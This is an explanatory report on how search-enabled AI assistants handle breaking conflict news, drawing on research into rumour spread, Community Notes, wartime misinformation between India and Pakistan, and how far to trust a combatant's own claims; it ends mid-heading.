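# How search-enabled AI assistants should handle fast-moving conflict news

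## What happens when a user asks an assistant about a war in progress

A search-enabled AI assistant is a chatbot that can look up web pages or social media posts before it answers. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI and Grok can all do this, and people use them to ask about wars that are still being fought. These questions are hard to answer because very few people know what happened in the first hours after an attack. Many of those who do know belong to one of the armies involved, and the armies have reasons to slant what they tell the press. The assistant still has to answer, usually within seconds.

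Suppose a user asks "Did the air base get hit?" an hour after posts about explosions first appeared. Local people have uploaded shaky videos of a glow on the horizon. One government says its strike succeeded, and the other says its air defences shot everything down. No reporter has got near the base, and nobody has published a satellite image. The assistant's answer depends on a series of steps, most of which the user doesn't see.

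### From question to reply

Companies build their assistants differently and publish few details, but the steps are much the same. The assistant interprets the question, decides whether to search, writes search queries, selects pages, weighs them and writes the reply.

The question can be hard to interpret. The user has not named the base, and "hit" could mean a missile on the runway, debris from an interception inside the fence, or a drone that came down in the next village. The assistant fills these gaps using the earlier conversation, the user's location if it has that, and whatever is prominent in the news. A wrong guess affects every later step. The question may also contain a false premise. "Why did they hit the air base?" assumes that the strike happened, so an assistant that simply gives a motive confirms the strike without checking it.

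The assistant then decides whether to search. Its language model learned from text that ends at a cutoff date, typically months in the past, so that text cannot cover tonight's explosions. The model does have background information, such as where the base is, which aircraft fly from it, and whether someone attacked it last spring. This background can lead to a fluent wrong answer, because an old strike on the same runway looks much like a new one. It can also make a true report look absurd, for instance if the two countries were at peace when the training text ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on five-option questions about same-day BBC stories. Chatbots that chose the right option 89–97% of the time with search did so only 51–61% of the time without it. The printed options probably raised even the lower scores,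 and a real user doesn't supply any. A question containing "tonight" will normally trigger a search, but "Is the air base operational?" might not, because it reads like a request for reference material.

Once the assistant decides to search, it turns the question into one or more queries. Google told reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that its AI-written answers can run several related searches in the background and merge the results. The wording of a query affects what it finds. A search for "air base destroyed" favours pages that use the word "destroyed", while a search for the base's name and today's date will also bring up denials. The language of the query matters too, because people living near the base are probably not posting in English.

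In the step called retrieval, the search tool returns a ranked list of pages and the assistant selects a handful to read, in full or only in extracts. An hour after the strike, the list may hold two official statements, a live blog, a short news agency item, some posts, and several long articles about a different attack on the same base last year. The old articles are the most complete and may well rank high. Commercial arrangements also affect retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues caution that a company with freer permission to crawl the BBC's pages has a built-in advantage on questions drawn from the BBC. They also found that chatbots answering about the same events relied on markedly different pools of sources, which someone using only one chatbot would not notice.

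To weigh the pages, the assistant mostly has to work out who could know what happened. Suppose four articles report that the base is on fire, but all four rely on the same ministry spokesman. This is circular reporting, in which many outlets repeat a single claim and make it look independently confirmed. To distinguish it from real confirmation, the assistant has to trace each article back to someone who could have seen the damage. It also has to check the times, because the live blog entry it read may have been superseded twenty minutes ago.

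The order of a reply matters as much as its content. If an assistant says "Yes, missiles hit the base" and puts a caution further down, most readers will come away believing the base was hit. NPR reports that Meta AI's answer about a false story gave its first caution in the sixth paragraph. An assistant can instead open by naming the government making the claim and add that the other side denies it, which takes one more line.

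### How a reply differs from a page of links

An ordinary search engine would have shown the same user a dozen headlines, each with an outlet's name and a time. The user could have seen that some contradicted others and that the boldest came from a ministry's own news agency. A chat reply combines the same pages and presents the ministry's claim and a reporter's doubts in the same tone, so the reader has to open the links to find out which source made each claim.

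It is uncertain how many readers click through to the sources. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed data from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. The evidence on chatbots is weaker. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey of 27 markets, found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. Much of that gap arises because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Among those users, roughly two in five say they always or often click through, though people can overstate how often they do this. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than those who click through from search or social media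 to be checking whether the story is right.

Nobody at the AI company reads the assistant's reply before the user does. In a newsroom, an editor can hold a story until a second source comes in, and if the story turns out wrong, the outlet can publish a correction where its readers will find it. Two people who ask an assistant the same question in slightly different words may get different answers, and there is no public copy of either answer to correct.

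Unlike a list of links, an assistant lets the user ask which government made a claim or get a local report translated. The Reuters Institute found that among people who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a news source is.

### Chatbots, search summaries and reply bots

A user could ask the air base question in three kinds of AI product, which behave differently enough that evidence about one does not apply to the others.

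A chatbot is the product described so far. Someone opens an app, asks, and gets a private reply that they can question further.

An AI summary is a block of text that Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo places above its search results without the user requesting it. Unlike Google, DuckDuckGo lets people turn the summaries off. Whether one appears depends on the query, and the companies explain little about how they decide. Google keeps its summaries, called AI Overviews, off certain news searches, particularly those on breaking stories, and shows a row of press articles instead. In the Reuters Institute's example of British searches about the Iran war, a query about the latest events brought up no Overview, but a more contextual one did. A search for "Did the air base get hit?" might therefore return only links, while "Why does the air base matter?" might return a summary.

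That restriction seems to lapse fairly soon. In July 2026, NPR put 30 questions to the search engines, all based on false stories that first appeared since December 2025, and Google showed an Overview for all but three. Google can apparently stop treating a claim as breaking news while propagandists are still pushing it.

A reply bot answers questions in public. On the social network X, a user can tag Grok under someone else's post and ask whether the post is true, and everyone who reads the thread can see the answer. The bot starts from the post, which is often an undated photo or video. A wrong answer can reach much of the post's audience.

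### How many people get news this way

Chatbots are still a minority source of news, though a growing one. The latest American figures, from Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), show that 15% of 5,166 adults surveyed in August get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. The figures are 70% for search engines and 59% for social media. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) adds that 65% never get news from a chatbot and just 1% prefer to get it that way. News use has room to grow, since about half of American adults now use chatbots for some purpose (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*).

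Weekly use of chatbots for news also rose worldwide, from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette points out that the same survey shows no rise in the UK or the US. The American survey that found a jump from 9% to 15% is more recent and asked about use "at least sometimes" rather than weekly use, which may explain the difference.

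Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* found that only 1% of American adults named a chatbot as the first place they go when a story breaks. In the same December 2025 survey, 36% named a preferred news organisation and 28% a search engine. Among adults under 30, a search engine was the most common answer, at 41%.

However, most people now encounter AI-written answers through search. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes and 59% often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that people who look up news on a search engine are often trying to learn more about a story or check whether it is true, as is the person asking about the air base. Going by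 these figures, the AI text that most Americans would see about a war is a search summary, where the search company allows one.

Much of the public's distrust of news from chatbots comes from people who don't use them. In the Reuters Institute survey, only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, with the figure at 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Still, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Haner's colleagues that they see inaccurate news there at least sometimes.

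### False acceptance and false rejection

An assistant can make two opposite errors about the air base. If the missiles missed but the assistant says the base is in flames, it has presented a false report as true, which is a false acceptance. If the missiles hit but the assistant dismisses the story as a rumour, it has presented a true report as false, which is a false rejection. Concern about AI and propaganda tends to focus on false acceptance, as do many tests. A test that contains only false stories, like NPR's, cannot detect false rejection, so an assistant that denied everything would do very well on it.

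Reducing one error can increase the other because the assistant works from incomplete evidence and has to draw a line somewhere. Imagine 100 reports of strikes, each an hour old, of which 60 are true. Under a loose rule the assistant confirms any strike that one news outlet has reported. Under a strict rule it waits for two outlets with separate sources. In every other case, under either rule, it tells the user that no strike took place. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

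| Rule for confirming | True reports confirmed | True reports denied (false rejections) | False reports confirmed (false acceptances) | False reports denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet | 54 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Two outlets with separate sources | 33 | 27 | 4 | 36 |

The strict rule removes 16 false acceptances and adds 21 false rejections. The assistant reads reports as well as before, but true and false reports look alike at that age, so a threshold that excludes most of the false ones also excludes many true ones.

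Some of the damage comes from treating a missing confirmation as a denial. The assistant could reply instead that one government claims a hit, the other denies it, and no independent source has confirmed either account. Most of the 27 denied strikes would then no longer count as errors. But an assistant could avoid every error by never committing to an answer, and a user with a brother stationed at the base would learn nothing from it. Many readers will also take "I found no reports of a strike" to mean that no strike happened, even though the statement is accurate when a search finds nothing.

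Accepting a false report does more harm when the user is about to repost it to thousands of followers, while rejecting a true one does more harm when a family is deciding whether to leave town that night. The assistant usually cannot tell which kind of user it is answering. Changing how much evidence it requires before accepting a report only lowers the risk to one group by raising the risk to the other. Better evidence can reduce both errors, for example when a search finds a local reporter's account from the scene, but an hour after the explosions that reporter may not have set out yet.

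## How rumours spread and are corrected in the first hours and days of a crisis

How long an assistant must wait for better evidence depends on how quickly witnesses, reporters and officials sort true claims from false ones. Most research on this is based on Twitter (now X) posts about earthquakes, bombings and shootings. There are fewer studies of wars, and they are more recent. Researchers call any unverified claim that circulates a "rumour", so a rumour can turn out to be true.

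### Whether users challenge false rumours

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile on 27 February 2010, and a tsunami reached the shore minutes later. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo gathered 4.7 million tweets from that day and the next three, and first described them in *Twitter under crisis* (2010). They picked seven news items that reliable sources later confirmed and seven rumours that proved false, then sorted the tweets about each by whether the writer affirmed, denied or questioned it. The first two rows below come from Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013), *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, and the last two are calculated from their counts.

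| Claims after the Chilean earthquake | Affirm | Deny | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven true items | 97.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Seven false rumours | 32.3% | 53.8% | 13.9% |
| The false rumours without the Valparaíso tsunami warning | 52.1% | 26.3% | 21.6% |
| The false rumour of looting in parts of Santiago | 90.8% | 0.8% | 8.3% |

Users almost never disputed the true items, while about two-thirds of the tweets on false rumours denied or questioned them. This is weak evidence that an observer could spot a false rumour from other users' reactions, because a single rumour, a false tsunami warning for Valparaíso, accounted for 605 of the 836 denials. On the other six false rumours, users affirmed the claim about twice as often as they denied it. The rumour of looting in Santiago drew only two denials in 240 tweets, so at the time it would have looked much like the true report of a looted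 supermarket in Concepción. The researchers also chose their 14 cases by hand, knowing which had proved true.

Users were posting about a tsunami in the towns of Iloca and Duao while the government ignored it, and the tsunami proved to be one of the most destructive parts of the disaster. An assistant that believed only officials would have wrongly rejected these reports.

Castillo and colleagues later trained software to predict which news topics readers would find credible, using features such as links, question marks and the number of people an author followed. The best version was right 62% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every topic credible. Both figures measure agreement with readers' impressions, which may be wrong.

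The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing gave a less hopeful picture. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected 10.6 million tweets over six days, starting about two and a half hours after the explosions. They counted posts that spread three false rumours and posts that corrected them:

- An eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon: 90,668 false posts and 2,046 corrections, or 44 to 1.
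- American special forces or private security contractors had carried out the attack: 3,793 and 212, or 18 to 1.
- A missing student, Sunil Tripathi, was one of the bombers: 22,819 and 4,485, or 5 to 1.

The rumour about the girl grew out of a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later a Twitter user assumed the child was a girl and a competitor, and within minutes someone else added a photograph of an unrelated girl in a race. Corrections peaked in roughly the same hour as the false posts but faded first, and the rumour kept circulating at a low level with hardly anyone correcting it.

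The rumour about Tripathi spread rapidly after users wrote that the suspects' names had come over the police radio. Posts naming him rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 within about twenty minutes, and some established news outlets repeated them. The police had never named him. Corrections were already increasing when the FBI and the press released the real names shortly before 6:40 in the morning, and the rumour died out within a few hours.

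The Chilean and Boston results differ partly because the Chilean table counts each distinct tweet once, while the Boston ratios include retweets. A false claim that 10,000 people copied counts once under the Chilean method and 10,000 times under the Boston one. The Boston method is closer to what a user scrolling through X would see, but a careful assistant should ignore the copies, as the Chilean method does.

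### How long it takes to settle a rumour

For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues worked with journalists who followed nine news events as they happened, including the Sydney café siege, the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. The journalists picked out widely shared tweets that contained rumours and, where they could, the later tweet that settled each one. The researchers then studied 330 threads, each consisting of one of these rumour tweets and its replies. The rumour proved true in 159 threads, proved false in 68 and remained unverified in the other 103.

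True rumours took a median of about two hours to settle, and false ones more than 14. This makes sense, because one clear photograph can prove that a gunman is in a building, while proving that there is no second gunman may require the police to search every room. The medians come from only 129 threads, because the journalists found no tweet that settled the rest. Rumours settled weeks later or outside Twitter are therefore missing, and the typical wait may be longer than these medians.

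Before a rumour was settled, users mostly supported it whether or not it was true. The most retweeted posts were early ones that supported an unverified rumour, and most of those retweets came within 20 minutes. Denials got the fewest retweets, even when they were correct. True rumours drew slightly more support than false ones, but the difference was too small to help much in judging a single claim.

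An assistant that rated early posts by how well sourced or confident they looked would have learned almost nothing about which rumours to believe. While the rumours were still unresolved, the median share of tweets offering some evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation, was 89% for those that later proved false and 85% for those that proved true. The people tweeting about both kinds of rumour also sounded about equally certain.

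### Whether false stories travel further than true ones

The best-known study of this question is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). It covers about 126,000 Twitter "cascades" from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. A cascade is an original tweet plus all the retweets that descend from it. The most successful 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them, such as account age and number of followers.

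Automated accounts did not explain the gap, which remained when the researchers removed those accounts. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, so the researchers suggest that people prefer to share what is new to them. They don't claim to have proved that novelty causes retweets.

Fact-checkers may choose to investigate false stories that have already spread widely. To test for this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check rumours that no fact-checking organisation had covered. This added 13,240 cascades and gave nearly identical results, which answers much of the objection. But the differences between true and false news were smaller for terrorism and natural disasters than for politics, so the overall figures may overstate the difference in the first hours after an attack.

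Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories passed through longer chains of people and spread more broadly at each step. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), and nearly all these differences disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. Any story that reaches more people tends to have longer chains and broader steps. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), if a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of sharing.

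The finding that false stories in this dataset reached more people still holds, as does the explanation that each person who saw one was more likely to pass it on. The idea that falsehood spreads in its own recognisable way does not. It is less clear whether the speed finding holds. In the lecture slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul lists speed, with a question mark, among the features that grow with a cascade's size, though the conclusion attributes the difference in speed to size as well. The six-times figure still describes these cascades, but it may not be a separate fact about how falsehood spreads.

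The size of a cascade is also more trustworthy than its shape because researchers can count the people who retweeted a story without guessing. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who passed the story to whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt about 28,000 of the cascades using different guesses. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two versions of the same cascade typically shared less than a fifth of their combined links. They also set aside 84,221 cascades, about two-thirds of the original collection, because nobody had retweeted them. Most posts of either kind are never retweeted, and the well-known differences come from the minority that spread.

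Other datasets give conflicting results on whether true or false content spreads better. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers the unrest in Chile and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that false content took two hours to engage 3,000 users and true content took six. But Zubiaga and colleagues found that early posts supporting a rumour got more retweets when the rumour proved true than when it proved false. The type of event may explain the difference. A real hostage-taking is as new and alarming as any hoax, but most of the true stories that fact-checkers look into are not.

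### How journalists, users and Community Notes correct rumours

News organisations help to start rumours as well as correct them. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, 38 of the 42 accounts with the highest ratios of followers to accounts followed belonged to news organisations. Accounts with high ratios tended to support rumours and link to an outside source, whether or not the rumours turned out to be true, while accounts that denied rumours tended to have lower ratios. A correct denial from a little-known local reporter can therefore compete with a mistaken report from a famous outlet, and a system that ranks sources by reputation would place the mistaken report first.

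Most ordinary users don't correct what they shared. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports on research into four false rumours from Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing. Between 86% and 91% of active users spread the false claims, and nearly as many did nothing to correct them. Even valid corrections do not always end a rumour. In *Rumors in Retweet*, Guess, Berinsky and colleagues (2018) studied this problem across four political events.

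X now relies heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections or added context that users write under other people's posts. X shows a note to everyone only after enough raters who usually disagree with each other have marked it helpful. That requirement makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it also delays them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean is much higher, at 65.7 hours, because some notes arrive many days later.

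*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time a Community Note appears, after about 15 hours. Only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time half of the post's spread is over. Retweets are concentrated even earlier. Starbird and colleagues cite previous research in which half of them came within the first hour.

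The delay has two parts. *Better with Experience* (2026), which studied health posts, found a median wait of six to seven hours for someone to write a note and another six to seven for raters to reach a verdict. AI tools that draft notes could shorten the first wait but not the second, which may even grow. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which means the total number of ratings barely changed.

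Most Community Notes never appear. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that 11% reach helpful status. Even posts that people actively doubt rarely display one. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no note of any kind and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. Displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. The absence of a note is therefore no evidence that a post is true, particularly while the post is new.

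### Rumours in a war

India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes from 7 to 10 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. *Truth is the casualty* (Reuters Institute, 2025) reports that Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker based in Delhi, had examined about 70 misleading posts by the end of the first day. Rizvi had also followed the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and thought false claims had come out more gradually there.

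The largest counts come from *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), a study of 437 misleading posts on X by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. Verified accounts published 179 of the posts, and only 73 of the 437, about one in six, carried a Community Note. The group argues that notes work poorly in South Asia because they cover few of its languages and have few contributors there, and it also objects that the system favours English posts. Because the researchers collected only posts they had judged misleading, their figures cannot show what share of wartime claims is false.

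A claim that India had destroyed the port of Karachi gathered 2 million views in a week without receiving a note, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation*. The report also found old footage presented as new, AI-generated videos of leaders, and false claims from a Pakistani government account that had apparently been hacked. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an explosion at the White House. A post from an official account is usually good evidence of what the organisation is claiming, but not if the account has been hacked.

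Television carried many of the same stories. The Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, and others reported an invasion of Karachi or Islamabad. None of this had happened. The Indian government issued its own fact-checks, but several outlets ignored them, and the channels later made few apologies or retractions. *The information crisis that brought India and Pakistan to the brink*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers who counted the misleading posts, accuses mainstream newsrooms of amplifying propaganda they should have filtered out. Any agreement among the channels was probably circular reporting, since Rizvi says most of the false claims began on X.

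Some people spread these claims knowing they were false. One X account with almost 100,000 followers told critics that the aim was to "confuse, mislead and break the thinking of the enemy". Article 14's *In India Pakistan conflict the right wing owns justifies tells everyone* quotes another post, "Every post is a bullet", and describes the accompanying view that people should bury news harmful to India even if it was true. Users who think this way cause both errors that an assistant has to avoid, because they push false reports of victories and attack true reports of losses.

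Governments can remove true reports too. During the fighting, India ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts there. It also blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about a day, until the site took down an article about Pakistan's claim that it had shot down a French-made Indian jet. Someone searching from India that day would have found less about the claim, whether or not it was true.

The same problems appeared in the war between Israel and Hamas after an explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed many civilians on 17 October 2023. Within hours, people were blaming different sides. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found a coordinated group of accounts copying the same text about the hospital. Other users treated the deletion of early posts, including one by Israel's official account, as conclusive proof that Israel was responsible. But people delete posts because they were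 wrong as well as embarrassing, so a deletion alone cannot establish who caused an explosion.

Some of the older findings apply to wars better than others. The findings about crowds probably carry over, because the same kinds of users still share alarming claims within minutes and pay less attention to denials. Deliberate deception should make the crowd's reaction an even weaker guide to whether a claim is true, since organised groups can fake both support and doubt.

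Research on how rumours end applies less well to armed conflict. In Boston, the FBI had strong reasons to publish the right names. An army whose runway has been hit may want to hide the damage, so its statement may settle what the public believes without establishing what happened. Zubiaga and colleagues describe a Second World War study in which an official statement changed many people's beliefs. Before President Roosevelt gave a speech about the losses at Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of American students thought the losses were greater than the government had admitted. After the speech, 46% of a similar group thought so.

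The share of early claims that prove true may also differ between wars and other crises. Castillo and colleagues thought that a large majority of the news on Twitter after the Chilean earthquake was true, and about 70% of the settled threads in Zubiaga and colleagues' study were true. The studies of misleading posts don't give a comparable figure for wars, and an assistant should not assume that a figure from an earthquake applies to them.

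### What an assistant can conclude in the first hours

If thousands of people are sharing a report that missiles hit the air base, that popularity should barely change how likely the assistant thinks the strike is. False stories spread more in the largest dataset, but true ones had a small advantage in the breaking-news study. Popularity is still a good reason to check a claim soon, because many people will be asking about it.

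Repetition adds little evidence if every report traces back to the same source. Starbird and colleagues' search for the rumour about the girl runner returned 93,353 tweets, of which only 3,275 were distinct, and most of those were variations on one made-up story. Videos of the same fire filmed by two residents from different streets would be stronger evidence than another thousand reposts.

In the first hour, an absence of denials is little evidence that a rumour is true. If the median false rumour takes more than 14 hours to resolve, most false rumours will still be unresolved after one hour. Denials are also weak evidence, particularly from a government that would deny the strike whether or not it happened. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, denials increased even after someone had confirmed a true rumour, because people who accepted the confirmation stopped posting while sceptics continued.

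The longer a rumour goes unconfirmed, the stronger the evidence that it is false. Suppose there are 100 rumours from a place that reporters can reach, and 70 are true. The numbers in this example are invented but roughly fit the two medians. After one hour, reporters have confirmed 20 of the true rumours and disproved one of the false ones. Of the 79 still open, 29 are false, or 37%, only slightly more than the 30% at the start. After six hours, they have confirmed 60 and disproved six in total. Of the 34 still open, 24 are false, or 71%. An assistant should therefore express more doubt about a rumour that is still unconfirmed after six hours than about one that is unconfirmed after one hour.

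A lack of confirmation counts against a report only if someone would have confirmed a true report by now. If soldiers are keeping reporters away from an air base and clouds are blocking the satellites' view, a real strike there could easily go unconfirmed for six hours. The assistant then has to ask whether anyone who could have seen the damage was free to report it. If nobody was, the lack of confirmation is not evidence against the strike.

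## How far to believe a combatant's own account

When no outsider can see an air base, the first day's news about it may come entirely from the two opposing armies. Both are combatant sources, meaning any government, armed force, armed group or controlled news outlet that is a party to the fighting. A combatant source often knows more than anyone else about what happened, but it also has a stake in what people believe. How far an assistant should trust it depends largely on the type of claim.

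### What combatants gain by misreporting

Armies usually know their own losses within hours, because they can count who came back, but they often keep quiet about them to protect morale or to avoid telling the enemy which weapons worked. In February 2019, an Indian missile brought down an Indian helicopter during a clash with Pakistan. India's air force chief acknowledged the mistake only in October, after a general election. When Russia lost the cruiser *Moskva* in 2022, it blamed a fire and a storm, while Ukraine said it had hit the ship with missiles. Armies rarely invent losses, so a loss that an army confirms is usually real, but its total may be incomplete.

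Combatants are tempted to exaggerate enemy losses because a high number pleases the public at home and helps sell the weapons involved. Honest mistakes also inflate the count. Two pilots may fire at the same aircraft and each report a kill, or a pilot may report a kill when an aircraft dives away trailing smoke but lands safely.

A combatant's incentive to understate or overstate civilian deaths depends on which side fired. An attacker gains from a low count and often cannot visit the site. The side under attack can count the bodies, but it gains sympathy from a high count and may list dead soldiers as civilians. After the fighting in the Jenin refugee camp in 2002, Palestinian officials spoke of about 500 dead. The United Nations later put the number of Palestinians killed at 52.

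A government has more reason to deny responsibility for a strike on civilians than to deny any other claim. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Pentagon at first said the airliner had been descending towards the ship, but the US Navy's own investigation found that it had been climbing. Armed groups sometimes have the opposite incentive, and claim attacks they did not carry out to look powerful.

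Historians can measure some of these errors where the other side kept records or left wrecks. The figures for 1940 compare British claims with German records available after the war. The Korean figure comes from US Air Force loss records. For Kosovo, *Newsweek* reported in 2000 on a US Air Force team that had searched the ground for destroyed vehicles.

| Claim | Number claimed | Later evidence | Overstatement |
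|---|---|---|---|
| British: German aircraft destroyed on 15 September 1940 | 185 | about 60 | 3 times |
| British: German aircraft destroyed in the whole Battle of Britain | about 2,700 | about 1,730 | 1.6 times |
| Soviet: American Sabre jets shot down in the Korean War | more than 600 | 224 lost to all causes | at least 2.7 times |
| NATO: Yugoslav tanks destroyed in Kosovo in 1999 | about 120 | 14 wrecks found | up to 9 times |

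These cases are famous partly because the claims were so wrong, so the typical error is probably smaller. The Kosovo search may also have missed wrecks that the Yugoslav army had towed away. Still, in all four cases the enemy had lost aircraft or tanks. The claim to have destroyed 185 aircraft was good evidence that the Germans had lost some, but poor evidence of how many. The air ministry overstated German losses by a factor of three that September day, but the figure it gave the same evening for Britain's own losses was roughly right. It announced about 25 aircraft lost, and the true number was just under 30.

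### How much a claim should change an assistant's mind

Probability theory has a rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the event seemed before the claim, and the posterior odds describe how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the claim is if the event happened than if it did not. If a government would make the claim whether or not the event happened, the ratio is close to 1 and the claim should barely change the odds, however firmly the government makes it.

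Suppose country B says it shot down one of country A's fighter jets last night. The numbers here are illustrative. Before seeing any reports, the assistant puts the probability that A lost a jet at 0.30, so the prior odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. B would announce a kill with probability 0.9 if it had shot down a jet, and with probability 0.5 if it had not, either by mistake or as propaganda. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8. Multiplying 0.43 by 1.8 gives posterior odds of 0.77, so B's announcement raises the probability of a loss to 0.44, which is still less likely than not.

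Now suppose A admits the loss. This is an admission against interest, a statement that damages the side making it. A might admit a real loss with probability only 0.3, but it would admit one that had not happened with a probability of perhaps 0.01. The ratio is 30, which raises the assistant's belief from 0.30 to 0.93. The table applies the same rule to other things the assistant might learn, each time starting from 0.30.

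| What the assistant learns | Probability if A lost a jet | Probability if A did not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B claims to have shot down a jet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| B makes no claim | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| A denies losing a jet | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| A admits losing a jet | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.93 |

B's silence is stronger evidence than its claim. B would announce a real kill nine times in ten, so if it says nothing, there probably was no kill. A's denial is weak evidence, because A would usually deny a real loss too. Most of these disputes begin with B claiming a kill and A denying it, which leaves the estimated probability of the kill at 0.34, close to where it started.

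Nobody knows the true value of a probability like the 0.5 for false announcements, and the result depends on it. If B announces false kills with probability 0.8, its claim raises the belief only to 0.33. If the probability is 0.2, the belief reaches 0.66. An assistant can estimate this probability roughly from how B's past claims of the same type turned out. Checkable details should also make a claim more credible, because a spokesman is less likely to make a false claim that is easy to disprove. A tail number and a crash site, for example, are easier to check than "several aircraft".

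Circular reporting can badly distort this calculation. Suppose five outlets carry B's claim, all from one press conference, and the assistant treats them as five separate witnesses. It multiplies by 1.8 five times, for a combined ratio of about 19, and its belief rises to 0.89, almost as high as after an admission. Because the five articles share one source, the assistant should apply the ratio only once, which leaves its belief at 0.44.

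Intelligence agencies have made this mistake too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts had about 100 reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories that came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false.

### The NATO system for grading sources

Intelligence officers have long dealt with unreliable informants. Under NATO's system, often called the Admiralty Code, they grade the source of each report with a letter and the information with a number.

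| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two scales are separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. F and 6 let an officer record that the source's reliability or the report's truth can't yet be judged. A new account posting from a town under attack is an F because it has no track record, rather than an E, which is for sources known to be unreliable.

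Experiments suggest that people find the grades hard to use consistently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that nearly nine in ten ratings from a US Army field exercise paired the matching grades, A with 1, B with 2 and so on, so officers were in effect giving one grade twice. Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains what probabilities the grades stood for. Their answers varied widely and depended more on the number than on the letter.

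The most relevant experiments for combatant sources are in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023). Mandel, Irwin and colleagues showed combinations of the letter and number grades to 25 professional analysts in one experiment and 27 in another, and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. These are small studies, but they suggest that analysts judge less consistently in just the cases that matter in a war, such as when a ministry with a poor record admits a defeat.

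An assistant could judge the source and the information separately, as this system does, without using its letter grades. A single reliability score for each outlet or government would not work well, because the British figures of September 1940 would have needed two scores. The top credibility grade, "confirmed by other sources", depends on how well the officer checks that the sources are separate, and five articles about one press conference could easily be graded 1.

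### The aircraft that India and Pakistan lost in May 2025

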